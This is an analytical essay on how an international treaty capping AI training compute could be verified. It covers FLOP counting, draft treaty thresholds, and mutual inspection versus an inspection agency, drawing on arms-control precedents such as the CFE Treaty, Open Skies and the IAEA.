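# Inspecting a treaty limit on AI computing power: mutual access, inspection design and great-power participation

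## What a compute cap limits and what inspectors would have to show

A compute cap is a treaty limit on how much computation anyone may use to train one AI system. Its supporters think the most powerful future systems could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction, and want to limit what those systems can do. Because nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before it is trained, they propose limiting the computation instead, which is easier to define and count.

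Several researchers have drafted such treaties, with proposed thresholds and inspectorates, and they describe many of the numbers as guesses. None of the treaties is in force, and as of late November 2026 there is no public sign that governments are negotiating one. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the dialogue might at most produce a way of reporting incidents. What the two leaders agreed on AI at their November meeting concerns human involvement in military operations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

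### Counting the computation

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, consists mainly of numbers, its parameters, which determine how it continues a text. Training sets those numbers. The developer's computers feed the model a piece of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shift the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. They repeat this over trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. All of it is arithmetic, and the unit for counting it is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A rule of thumb gives the total:

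training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more operations.

For a model with 40 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 close to this, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer could train the 40-billion-parameter model on only about 4 trillion tokens, or train a smaller model on more text. The cap limits the product of parameters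 and tokens but not the quality of the data or the algorithms, which is why Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects AI to keep improving under a cap.

Developers do this arithmetic on AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of operations in parallel. The chips' computing power is usually measured against Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. An H100-equivalent is the quantity of other chips that matches the computing power of one H100. A cluster is a group of chips with data links fast enough to let them work on one training run together. No cluster reaches its rated speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. The share of its rated speed that a cluster does reach is its utilisation, and Scher and colleagues treat 50% as realistic but optimistic.

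### The caps in the drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which Finke credits to Miotti and Wasil jointly, is an early draft treaty that would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and require states to regulate those above 10²¹ FLOP. Members would report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips and meet every year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expects to fall as algorithms improve.

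This draft counts FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which take less time to process. Read literally, the ban would miss most of the arithmetic in a modern training run. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, avoid this problem. Their agreement counts either the raw number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching to a smaller format.

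The MIRI agreement divides training into bands by total FLOP. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must first submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and may start only after American and Chinese inspectors on site have approved the run in writing. Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. A lower limit of 10²³ applies to further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ in mid-2025, many of them with parameters that anyone can download. States cannot recall those models, but they can prevent large-scale further training of them.

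The MIRI agreement limits hardware as well as training. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared site, a data centre that its state has reported to the other members and opened to inspection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, notes that a treaty can set its threshold as either total computation, in FLOP, or processing speed, in FLOP per second. The agreement uses both, capping training by total computation and hardware by speed, because a group with little processing speed outside the declared sites would need years to reach an illegal total. To stop a state from counting one large cluster as several small ones, the agreement treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their data links exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same task.

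The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It shares its training limits, its threshold of 16 H100-equivalents and much of its wording with the MIRI agreement. Its annotations describe that threshold as double the clearly safe limit in the book. The two texts set up different inspecting bodies. The MIRI agreement creates a Coalition Technical Body under a council that initially consists of the United States and China. The companion draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency under a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

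All of these caps are meant to change over time. In the MIRI agreement, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Finke describes the opposite change, in which members loosen the agreement by raising the cap in steps. Inspectors would need to be able to check compliance with future caps as well as the current one.

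### Undeclared clusters and declared chips

Inspectors would have two tasks, both named in a single paragraph of Miotti's draft. They would have to show that no member has an undeclared cluster, meaning a group of AI chips it should have reported but did not, and that nobody uses the chips at declared sites for training above the cap. Doing only one of these would achieve little, because even perfect supervision of declared sites could miss a cluster in a disused mine, and inspectors with a complete list of chips would still not know what the chips were computing.

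The search for undeclared clusters has to cover a state's whole territory and establish that none are there. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls detecting such "dark compute" a critical challenge for agreements of this kind. Scher and colleagues think that finding 100,000 chips is easy and finding 10,000 is probably easy too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Their own threshold of 16 chips falls in that last range, and they admit that enforcing it would be hard.

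Two tools from older arms control help with this search. National technical means are a state's own ways of watching another state without its help: satellites, aircraft, thermal imaging, the interception of signals and, in the MIRI definition, cyber capabilities. The MIRI agreement forbids members to interfere with these methods or hide things from them. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site at the request of another member. Under the MIRI agreement, the host state must open the site within 24 hours of the council's call. Until the site opens, officials of a member state may watch it and search people and vehicles as they leave. No member has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

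A challenge inspection under the MIRI agreement requires the consensus of the council, which starts with two members, the United States and China. As written, each could veto a challenge inspection on its own territory, even though these are the two countries where such inspections matter most. In the companion draft, a simple majority of the 15 states on the council can order an inspection.

At a declared site, the chips' location is known, but it is hard to verify how they are used. MIRI's agreement and its companion both let people keep running existing AI models, which is called inference and uses the same chips and the same kind of arithmetic as training. A site with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs more than 10²⁷ operations a year, over a thousand times the cap, and all of it may be legal if the site only answers customers' questions. Besides counting operations, inspectors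 therefore have to find out what the operations were for, and whether a hundred small training runs were really one large run.

The evidence for that lies in code, data, network traffic and the models themselves, all of which companies and armed forces guard closely. Arms-control negotiators handle this sort of conflict through managed access, which means rules that let the inspected state protect its secrets while still showing whether it is complying. For example, the host might cover a screen or limit where inspectors may walk. The MIRI agreement applies a version of this at sites that matter for national security, with less physical access for foreign inspectors and more automated measurement. How much inspectors can still establish under such rules is a separate question.

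### How fast a cluster reaches the cap

The time that a cluster needs to reach the cap is the total FLOP divided by the FLOP per second that the cluster actually delivers. For 100,000 H100s at 10¹⁵ operations per second each and 40% utilisation, the delivered speed is 4 × 10¹⁹, and 10²⁴ divided by 4 × 10¹⁹ is 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours. The same sum for other clusters gives these times:

| H100s in the cluster | Utilisation | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
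|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40% | 4 minutes | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 40% | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 40% | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100 | 40% | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 16 | 50% | 2 weeks | 4 years |

The bottom row depends on the number format. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in only two years, because they assume training on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The time in the top row is probably too short, since 100,000 chips are hard to keep busy on so small a job. But an operator could put a tenth of the chips on the illegal run, leave the rest on ordinary work, and still finish in three days.

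These times rule out periodic visits as the main check on a large site. If inspectors come once a year, any cluster of more than about 80 H100s can complete a forbidden run between visits. Monthly visits raise that figure to about 1,000 chips and daily visits to about 29,000, which is still well short of the largest sites. Inspectors who arrive after an illegal run will also find little evidence, because the run doesn't alter the chips and leaves mostly files and logs, which the operator can copy elsewhere, edit or delete. A large declared site therefore needs some form of continuous measurement, and the MIRI agreement accordingly requires continuous verification on site.

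Inspectors have more time when they are searching for undeclared data centres, because the chips must be manufactured and the site needs a building, power and cooling. Finke, using data from the research group Epoch AI, puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at around four months. Yearly inspections could miss a project that fast, but inspectors would have weeks or months to find signs of it in satellite images and purchase records. The 24-hour notice of a challenge inspection also suits this task fairly well, because a state would struggle to remove thousands of chips in a day while foreign officials search the lorries. The same notice is far too long for catching illegal training at a known site. In 24 hours, a cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform three and a half times the computation that the cap allows, or the operator can wipe the disks.

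A lower cap would make inspection harder. If members cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP to keep up with better algorithms, the times in the right-hand column would all fall by a factor of ten, and the 16 chips outside the declared sites would need about five months to reach the new limit.

### Who inspects, and with what

Proposals for checking a cap differ in two ways. The first is who employs the inspectors. Under mutual inspection, members send their own inspectors to one another's sites, so American officials would inspect Chinese data centres and Chinese officials would inspect American ones. The alternative is an inspection agency, an international body whose own staff inspect on behalf of all members.

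The two closely related drafts differ on who inspects and who sees the results. In the MIRI agreement, the technical body coordinates the work, but American and Chinese inspectors are present in the training facility, each country runs its own verification effort, and the body must pass everything it learns to both governments. The If Anyone Builds It draft gives the work to the agency, which keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it concludes that a run violates the treaty. A government that trusts only its own officials will prefer the first arrangement, while one that fears espionage by its main rival has reason to prefer the second. Miotti left the matter to later negotiations.

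The other choice is whether to rely on people or equipment. People can visit sites, count chips, read records and question staff. Equipment can record power use, heat and network traffic around the clock, and future chips might report on their own activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of verification methods, rates physical inspection as deployable now but labour-intensive and incapable of continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues want people on site at first because they suspect that chip owners could bypass today's remote monitoring. Where even on-site inspection does not give enough assurance, their agreement requires the owner to switch the chips off.

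In principle, any inspector can use any tool. An agency can install sensors, and a rival state can send people. But the choice of inspector and the choice of tool affect each other, since a government that does not trust the agency's staff is unlikely to trust a sensor the agency built.

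## The case for treaty members inspecting one another

Under mutual inspection, each government gets its evidence from people it employs. If American officials count the chips and read the logs in a Chinese data centre themselves, Washington need not worry that someone softened the findings. It would have that worry about an inspection agency, because China would also be a member and could put pressure on the director or place its own people on the staff. Beijing would have the same worry about American influence. A rival's inspectors also have good reason to search thoroughly, since their own country is in danger if they miss a violation.

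A member that turns inspectors away can also expect the others to refuse its own teams, without waiting for a council to vote. Inspection by members is common. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found that 53% of the verification mechanisms in multilateral arms-control agreements rely on the parties' own inspectors.

However, a government's own inspectors may convince only that government. If Chinese inspectors reported an illegal training run in Texas and their American hosts denied it, the other members would have to choose whom to believe. Existing treaties reduce this problem by using mixed teams and reports that both sides sign.

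### Mutual inspection in Antarctica and Europe

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 gives broad inspection rights to its 29 consultative parties, the members with a vote. According to the Lowy Institute, any of them may inspect every research station and any ship or aircraft that is loading or unloading, and may also inspect from the air. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020) quotes the central rule, which opens all areas to inspection "at all times". There is no quota on visits. *Inspections Under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty*, a US State Department handbook, describes the visits as unannounced inspections to enforce the continent's demilitarisation.

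Members have used this right sparingly. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections* says Australian teams have carried out inspections on 12 occasions since 1963, roughly once every five years. Molodezhnaya, once the largest Soviet station, had no inspection on the ground from 1983 until some time after 2010. The program's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections* reports that the Australians who ended that gap found a high level of compliance at every station they visited. No member has withdrawn from the treaty, and *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) treats inspection and information exchange as key to members' assurance about one another. But Antarctic stations hold few secrets, so open access reveals little that the host wants to protect. A data centre that trains a country's best AI models is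 more like a military base, where open access would reveal much more.

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty, opened military bases to inspection. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact accepted equal ceilings on tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each party listed the units and depots that held such weapons, and the treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* used that list to set a quota of inspections that the party could not refuse. The quota equalled 20% of the listed units and depots in the first 120 days, 10% a year during the three years in which the parties destroyed their surplus weapons, 20% in the next 120 days, and 15% a year after that.

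By January 2008 the parties had carried out more than 5,500 inspections and eliminated over 69,000 weapons, according to an American fact sheet, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (2008). The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* gives about 6,000 inspections through 2008, and Graef, in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, notes estimates from 50,000 to more than 70,000 weapons eliminated.

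Russia hosted roughly 50 inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association, until it stopped accepting them in December 2007. NATO's members kept to the treaty for almost four more years before the United States and its allies closed their bases to Russian inspectors. The other parties kept inspecting one another until 2023, when Russia formally withdrew and NATO suspended the treaty. Graef traces the collapse to quarrels over NATO's enlargement and over Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova. The inspections may have contributed too. In 2007 Yuri Baluyevsky, then Russia's top general, complained that the treaty let the United States monitor Russian troops constantly. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced* suggests that stopping the inspections may have been the Kremlin's main aim.

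The Vienna Document, a politically binding agreement on military openness, has a simpler quota. According to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), participating states must accept up to three inspections of military sites a year, with some sensitive areas excluded. Inspections averaged 90 a year between 1992 and 2012, and evaluation visits averaged 45, according to Wikipedia's article *Vienna Document*. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023) recounts that in 2021, when Russian forces were gathering near Ukraine, Russia refused to explain its activities to Ukraine but accepted a Swiss inspection in the border regions of Voronezh and Belgorod. Early in 2022, shortly before the invasion, Russia stopped hosting inspections, citing the pandemic. A year later it also withheld its military data, and a Russian diplomat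 told state news agency TASS that Ukraine's armed forces might use them. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concludes that the arms-control measures drew attention to the build-up but could not reverse it or prevent the attack.

Under the Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory. A host may not declare any area off limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. The observing and observed states both get the images, and any other member can buy copies. The Congressional Research Service (2019) counted 1,500 flights by October 2019. The United States left in November 2020, citing Russian violations, according to Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

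Russia then demanded that the remaining members promise in writing not to pass images of its territory to the United States. Sixteen European members rejected the ultimatum, and Russia left in December 2021. The other 32 members pledged to continue, but almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, and NATO's members do not overfly one another. In *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Graef doubts that missions over Europe still have a purpose without Russia. A compute cap would probably be weakened even more by losing a great power, because few countries have large numbers of AI chips.

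### Declarations and quotas

Most of the rules for inspecting data centres could come from the CFE Treaty, starting with the declarations. Once a year, each member would give the others a list of its sites above the threshold, with the location, floor plan, operator, and number and type of chips at each. Under the CFE Treaty, the host also had to explain any difference between the number of weapons at a site and the number it had last reported. A data centre operator could likewise explain which chips had arrived, failed or been moved since the declaration.

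Members would have to decide whether a foreign-run data centre counts as the host country's site or the operator's country's. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) found in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that American companies operated 48%, by investment value, of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, based on data up to the third quarter of 2024. The CFE Treaty had a similar problem with troops stationed abroad. It counted an inspection of American tanks in Germany against the American quota, and both countries supplied escorts. If a compute treaty copied this rule, an inspection of an American company's data centre in Brazil would count against the American quota, and both American and Brazilian officials would escort the inspectors.

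The simplest way to share out visits is for every member to inspect every other member once a year. Each of the n members then makes n − 1 visits, so the total is n(n − 1). Ten members would make 90 visits a year and thirty would make 870, almost ten times as many. The visits would also be badly distributed, because in a treaty with thirty members, a country with one small data centre would receive 29 a year, the same as the United States.

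The CFE Treaty had 30 parties and so 870 inspecting pairs, but 5,500 inspections in its first fifteen years make only about 360 a year. Its quotas depended on how many units and depots the parties had declared. For a compute cap, declared computing power is a better basis, because one site may hold 100 chips and another 100,000:

visits received = total visits that year × member's share of all declared compute

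Members can set the total number of visits according to how much checking they want and can afford. Thirty members could, for example, choose to make about 100 visits a year instead of 870. The number would rise slightly if every member had to accept at least one, as the CFE Treaty required.

The United States would receive most of these visits. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate from the market analysts Synergy Research Group (2025) that the United States has 54% of the world's compute capacity. The American share of AI chips in particular could be higher or lower. There is no equally direct figure for China. Richardson and colleagues find that Chinese companies operate 5% of the projects in their data by value, but regard this as a likely underestimate because so little information is public.

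For illustration, suppose a treaty has ten members, of which the United States has 54% of the declared compute, China 14% and the other eight 4% each. Only the American figure comes from an estimate. Members agree on 100 visits a year, and they adopt the CFE rule that nobody has to accept more than half of its quota from the same inspecting state. If the United States and China make all the visits this rule allows, and the other eight make the rest, the result is:

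| Member | Share of declared compute | Visits received | Visits sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 54% | 54 | 23 |
| China | 14% | 14 | 43 |
| Each of the other eight | 4% | 4 | about 4 |

The United States would host more than twice as many visits as it made, while China would make three times as many as it hosted. This fits poorly with the idea that members accept inspection in return for the right to inspect others. The Open Skies Treaty avoids such an imbalance by allowing any two members the same number of flights over each other (Government of Canada, *Treaty On Open Skies*, 2002). That rule cannot work with these quotas, because the United States would have to make 54 visits abroad to match the 54 it receives, and the other nine members together accept only 46. The same problem arises whenever one member holds more than half of the compute.

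The exchange is even, though, relative to each country's share of compute. China could make 27 visits to the United States, which has 54% of the compute, and the United States could make 7 to China, which has 14%, so each side gets half a visit per percentage point. An American negotiator could argue that a country with fewer chips needs fewer visits for the same coverage, but it would still be hard to win domestic support for the quotas.

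Quotas based on declarations also reward hiding chips, because a member that declares less receives fewer visits. Members could base the quotas partly on an independent estimate, for instance from chip sales. They would also need challenge inspections. The CFE Treaty allowed these in any area of up to 65 square kilometres, and they could take up as much as 23% of the declared-site quota in the treaty's final phase. At that rate, the United States would face up to 12 a year in the example and China 3. But the host could refuse a challenge inspection if it gave "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no treaty-limited weapons. A refusal did not use up quota, so the inspectors could immediately name another area. With a compute cap, undeclared clusters are half of the problem, so members should not accept such a broad right to refuse.

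Allies could also use up a member's quota with friendly visits. The CFE Treaty limited each party to five inspections a year of any other party in its own group, and these counted against the host's quota. Even under that rule, six allies of the United States could together take 30 of its 54 inspections, leaving 24 for everyone else, fewer than the 27 that China could otherwise make. A quota of four would be even easier to use up, since two allies could make two visits each. It would be better not to count allied visits against the quota at all. Members would then have to agree each year on who is allied with whom. The CFE Treaty's fixed groups were soon out of date, because the Warsaw Pact had dissolved before the treaty entered into force.

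At the CFE Treaty's final rate of 15% a year, an average site would receive a visit about every seven years. Visiting teams could count chips, compare serial numbers with the declaration and check that nobody had tampered with the measuring equipment, but the largest sites would still need continuous checks. Resident inspectors, as in the MIRI agreement, are harder to arrange when a treaty has many members. If a treaty had thirty members and each of the 29 foreign ones wanted two residents, every such site would have 58 foreign inspectors. A joint resident team would be more practical.

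### Notice, teams and reports

The CFE Treaty gave the host little warning of which site the inspectors had chosen. The inspecting state announced its team at least 36 hours before it reached the border, but could wait up to 16 hours after arrival to name the first site. The host then had to get the team there within nine hours, or fifteen if the terrain was difficult. Like the 24-hour notice in the MIRI agreement, this warning is short enough for counting chips but too long for catching illegal training, since the operator would probably start hiding evidence as soon as the team landed. To see a run in progress, inspectors need to be on site already or have the right to arrive without warning, as they do under the Antarctic Treaty.

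A CFE team had up to nine inspectors and could split into three groups. A compute team could split similarly, with one group counting hardware, another examining power and network equipment, and a third going through training records with the operator's staff. CFE inspectors could bring cameras, tape measures and laptops, but the host could impound anything capable of functions unrelated to the inspection. The Open Skies Treaty requires sensors to be commercially available to all members, so that everyone can study what a visitor is using. The same rule would suit the measuring equipment inspectors bring into a data centre.

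The CFE Treaty's access rules would not transfer as easily. Escorts could keep inspectors out of any room or building whose only entrances were personnel doors no more than two metres wide, and out of any container with a dimension under two metres. A tank could not get into these spaces, so the limits protected many of the host's secrets without making tanks easier to hide. But a rack of AI chips fits through an ordinary door. Inspectors looking for chips would have to enter rooms that escorts could close to CFE inspectors, and the host would have to protect its secrets in some other way.

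Before leaving the site, CFE inspectors wrote a factual report in a standard format. The escorts could add comments and had to countersign it within an hour. Both states kept a copy, and normally the treaty's joint committee could see it too. This helps other members decide whether to believe inspectors from a rival state, because they can see which facts both sides accept and where they differ. In a compute treaty, the report could list the chips present, the serial numbers checked, the state of the seals and any unanswered questions, and go to all members. Including inspectors from several countries would make the report more credible. The United States would find it harder to dismiss a Chinese team's report on the site in Texas if a Brazilian and an Indian engineer had also signed it.

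Members would have to limit who else gets these reports. Vladimir Putin said in December 2020 that Russia could not let NATO members fly over its territory because they would pass everything to the Americans, who had just left the Open Skies Treaty. A compute treaty could forbid members from passing reports to outsiders and require a member that withdraws to return the ones it holds, but neither rule would stop a determined ally from sharing what it knows.

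Inspectors also need protection from the host. CFE inspectors had much of the immunity that diplomats enjoy, including immunity from arrest, and could contact their embassy throughout the visit. The host was responsible for their safety. But a party could remove any name from another party's list of inspectors, and the other party had no right to object. If a compute treaty kept this rule, a host could remove the few people who understand large training clusters. Limiting the number of names a member may remove each year would help.

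A host can also obstruct inspections without harassing anyone. Graef describes how Russia, under Open Skies, introduced quarantine rules for foreign teams that made it practically impossible to fly on schedule. The CFE Treaty excused delays caused by events outside the host's control. Members of a compute treaty could instead treat any long delay as a refusal, whatever the reason, and let the inspecting state withhold the same number of visits in return until the host has made up for the delay.

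### Small members and possible spies

A common objection is that small states could not staff their own teams. In the example above, each of the eight smaller members makes about four visits a year with teams of nine, so it must fill about 36 places a year with people who can count hardware and follow a training run. Few foreign ministries employ such people. Open Skies members had the same difficulty with aircraft. At the end of 2021, only eight states had certified observation aircraft with sensors, and one of them, Bulgaria, had stopped flying.

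Members can get around this by sharing equipment, inspection teams and flight rights. Canada and France use the same sensor pod, which fits either country's aircraft. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg carried out the 500th Open Skies flight, over Bosnia and Herzegovina, with observers from Canada, Norway and the Czech Republic, according to the OSCE's *500th flight marks milestone in Open Skies treaty* (2008). In Antarctica, the United Kingdom, Peru and Australia inspected 14 working stations together from a British icebreaker, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*. The CFE Treaty let any party include other parties' inspectors in its team. An Open Skies member may also transfer its flight rights to another member if the country to be overflown agrees.

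A small state could learn more from inspections under a compute cap by joining shared teams. With 36 inspector places, it could put one engineer on each of 36 shared teams instead of sending four nine-person teams of its own. It would see nine times as many inspections for the same staff time, but it would have to rely on colleagues for whatever its own engineer could not check.

Sharing also makes a small state dependent on its partner. Belarus and Russia formed a group under Open Skies with a joint quota of up to 42 flights a year, and Belarus used Russian equipment. When Russia left, Belarus had no aircraft or sensors of its own and neither made nor received any flights in 2022. Members of a compute treaty could avoid this by joining several pools or by sharing equipment that no single country owns.

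The other objection is that each added inspector might be a spy. Baluyevsky made a similar complaint about the CFE Treaty, and data centres probably hold more worth stealing than tank depots. In the example, 54 teams of nine would make 486 individual visits to American sites in a year, some of them by the same people. If nine countries each sent a full team to the same site, 81 foreigners would enter it, but a shared team with one inspector from each country would bring in only nine. Its members could also watch one another, since an Indian engineer would have no reason to ignore a Chinese colleague copying files.

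A shared team would need fewer inspectors, but all nine countries would still have someone inside, and one well-placed spy may be enough. Fewer countries would have people at the most sensitive sites if small states accepted shared reports instead of sending inspectors. Those states would then rely on other countries' inspectors, as they would with an agency. Many might accept this, because they could never have checked a frontier data centre alone. The United States and China would probably still insist on sending their own people, and most of the espionage risk at the largest sites comes from those two inspecting each other.

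## The case for an international inspection agency

An inspection agency can send one team to a data centre in Texas and share its report with every member government, so the number of visits depends on the number of sites and how closely each needs watching. A small country that joins the treaty adds only its few data centres to the workload. The United States and China also do not have to admit each other's officials, although the agency's own inspectors could still spy.

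The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). The parties to the CFE Treaty managed about 360 inspections a year.

Other governments may also trust an agency's findings more than a rival's. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. This contradicted the US government, and the IAEA turned out to be right. The United States invaded anyway, so even a correct and neutral finding may not restrain a great power.

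An agency can also own measuring equipment and maintain it for decades. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists about 55,600 items in use at its headquarters and in 59 states, and puts the availability of its cameras, sensors and electronic seals above 99.9%. Many of these devices send data directly to the agency's offices. In Ukraine, the agency has used them to keep track of nuclear material at plants that inspectors had trouble reaching. If thirty members of a compute treaty each installed their own equipment instead, every large site would need 29 foreign sets.

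All of this depends on the host's cooperation. According to a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, and could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. An interim accord with the United States gave inspectors access to Iran again in June 2026, but Tehran indicated that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026).

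### How common agencies are

Many arms-control agreements have no inspectors. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, examined 128 agreements going back to 1817 and found no oversight for 40% of the weapons they regulate. In April 2026 the centre invited arms-control professionals, researchers and students to search its data for lessons about AI, and more than 20 teams did so over two days (Alva Myrdal Centre, *AMC Data*).

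Two of the teams studied the same 99 verification mechanisms, which are separate treaty provisions for checking compliance, in agreements from 1959 to 2015. Chennery and colleagues found that 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral treaties rely on the parties' own inspectors. In multilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other under 53% of the mechanisms, a body created by the treaty inspects under 26%, and an existing outside body inspects under 21%. Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, add the last two figures and see a strong precedent for an AI inspectorate. But the percentages imply 20 mutual mechanisms and 18 institutional ones, so mutual inspection is still slightly more common even in multilateral treaties.

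Agencies have a clearer lead in challenge inspections. They run 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms in the data, but only 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall. Chennery and colleagues found that agency inspectors tend to have access to wider areas, while members' own inspectors can examine particular items more closely. Under a compute cap, an agency would therefore be suited to searching for undeclared clusters, and rival states' inspectors to examining declared chips closely. Leklem and Maheshwari add that agencies use remote monitoring at eight or nine times the rate of mutual systems.

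These counts measure what treaties permit, so a mechanism that has never been used counts as much as one that uncovers violations every year. A single treaty can also supply several mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues say the 99 mechanisms come from 31 agreements, while Leklem and Maheshwari say 33. The coding may also contain errors. Leklem and Maheshwari report that every clause against interfering with national technical means is in a bilateral treaty, and that including one in a multilateral AI treaty would be novel. But the nuclear test-ban treaty, which is multilateral, has such a clause, as the text published by the CTBTO shows.

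*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification is. The three highest scores, between 54 and 59, went to treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other. The paper concludes that multilateral treaties have weaker verification than bilateral ones, even when the weapons are equally dangerous. But Miars and colleagues chose the scoring weights themselves, and gave less weight to the inspectors' independence than to the depth of their access. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the IAEA verified, came fourth with 49. An agency can therefore have strong powers, at least over a country that several great powers are pressing to accept them.

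### The IAEA and the nuclear powers

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors count and measure the material, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency compares what the state reports with what inspectors collect and what analysts learn from other sources, such as news reports and tips from other states. About once a year, the agency draws a conclusion about the state. For AI, Krawec suggests confidential lists of all the hardware in a data centre, but rates their feasibility as low for now because no central body exists to demand them.

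IAEA checks on declared material did not uncover Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991. The agency therefore introduced the Additional Protocol, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) says expands its tools for verifying that a state has no undeclared material. States that accept the protocol must report more of their nuclear industry and let inspectors visit places where they have declared no nuclear material. The protocol is optional, and by June 2025 it was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA. A compute treaty would need equivalent powers to search for undeclared clusters, and these would have to apply to every member from the start.

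The biggest obstacle to copying the IAEA is its treatment of the great powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The five nuclear powers it recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) accept inspection under voluntary offers. They choose which facilities to offer, and the IAEA selects some of those, but the owner may still withdraw material from safeguards. The resulting conclusion, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, is only that material in "selected facilities" either remained in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow. A compute cap with the same exemption would leave out the United States and China.

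### Chemical weapons and nuclear tests

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects great powers on the same terms as its other members. The United States, Russia and China all belong to it, and its inspectors verified the destruction of the American and Russian stockpiles. The OPCW also routinely inspects chemical plants, giving 48 hours' notice at those that handle the more dangerous industrial chemicals and 120 hours' notice at most others.

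Any OPCW member may also request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours. But no member is publicly known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. The United States and its allies launched air strikes after the chemical attack in Douma in April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection.

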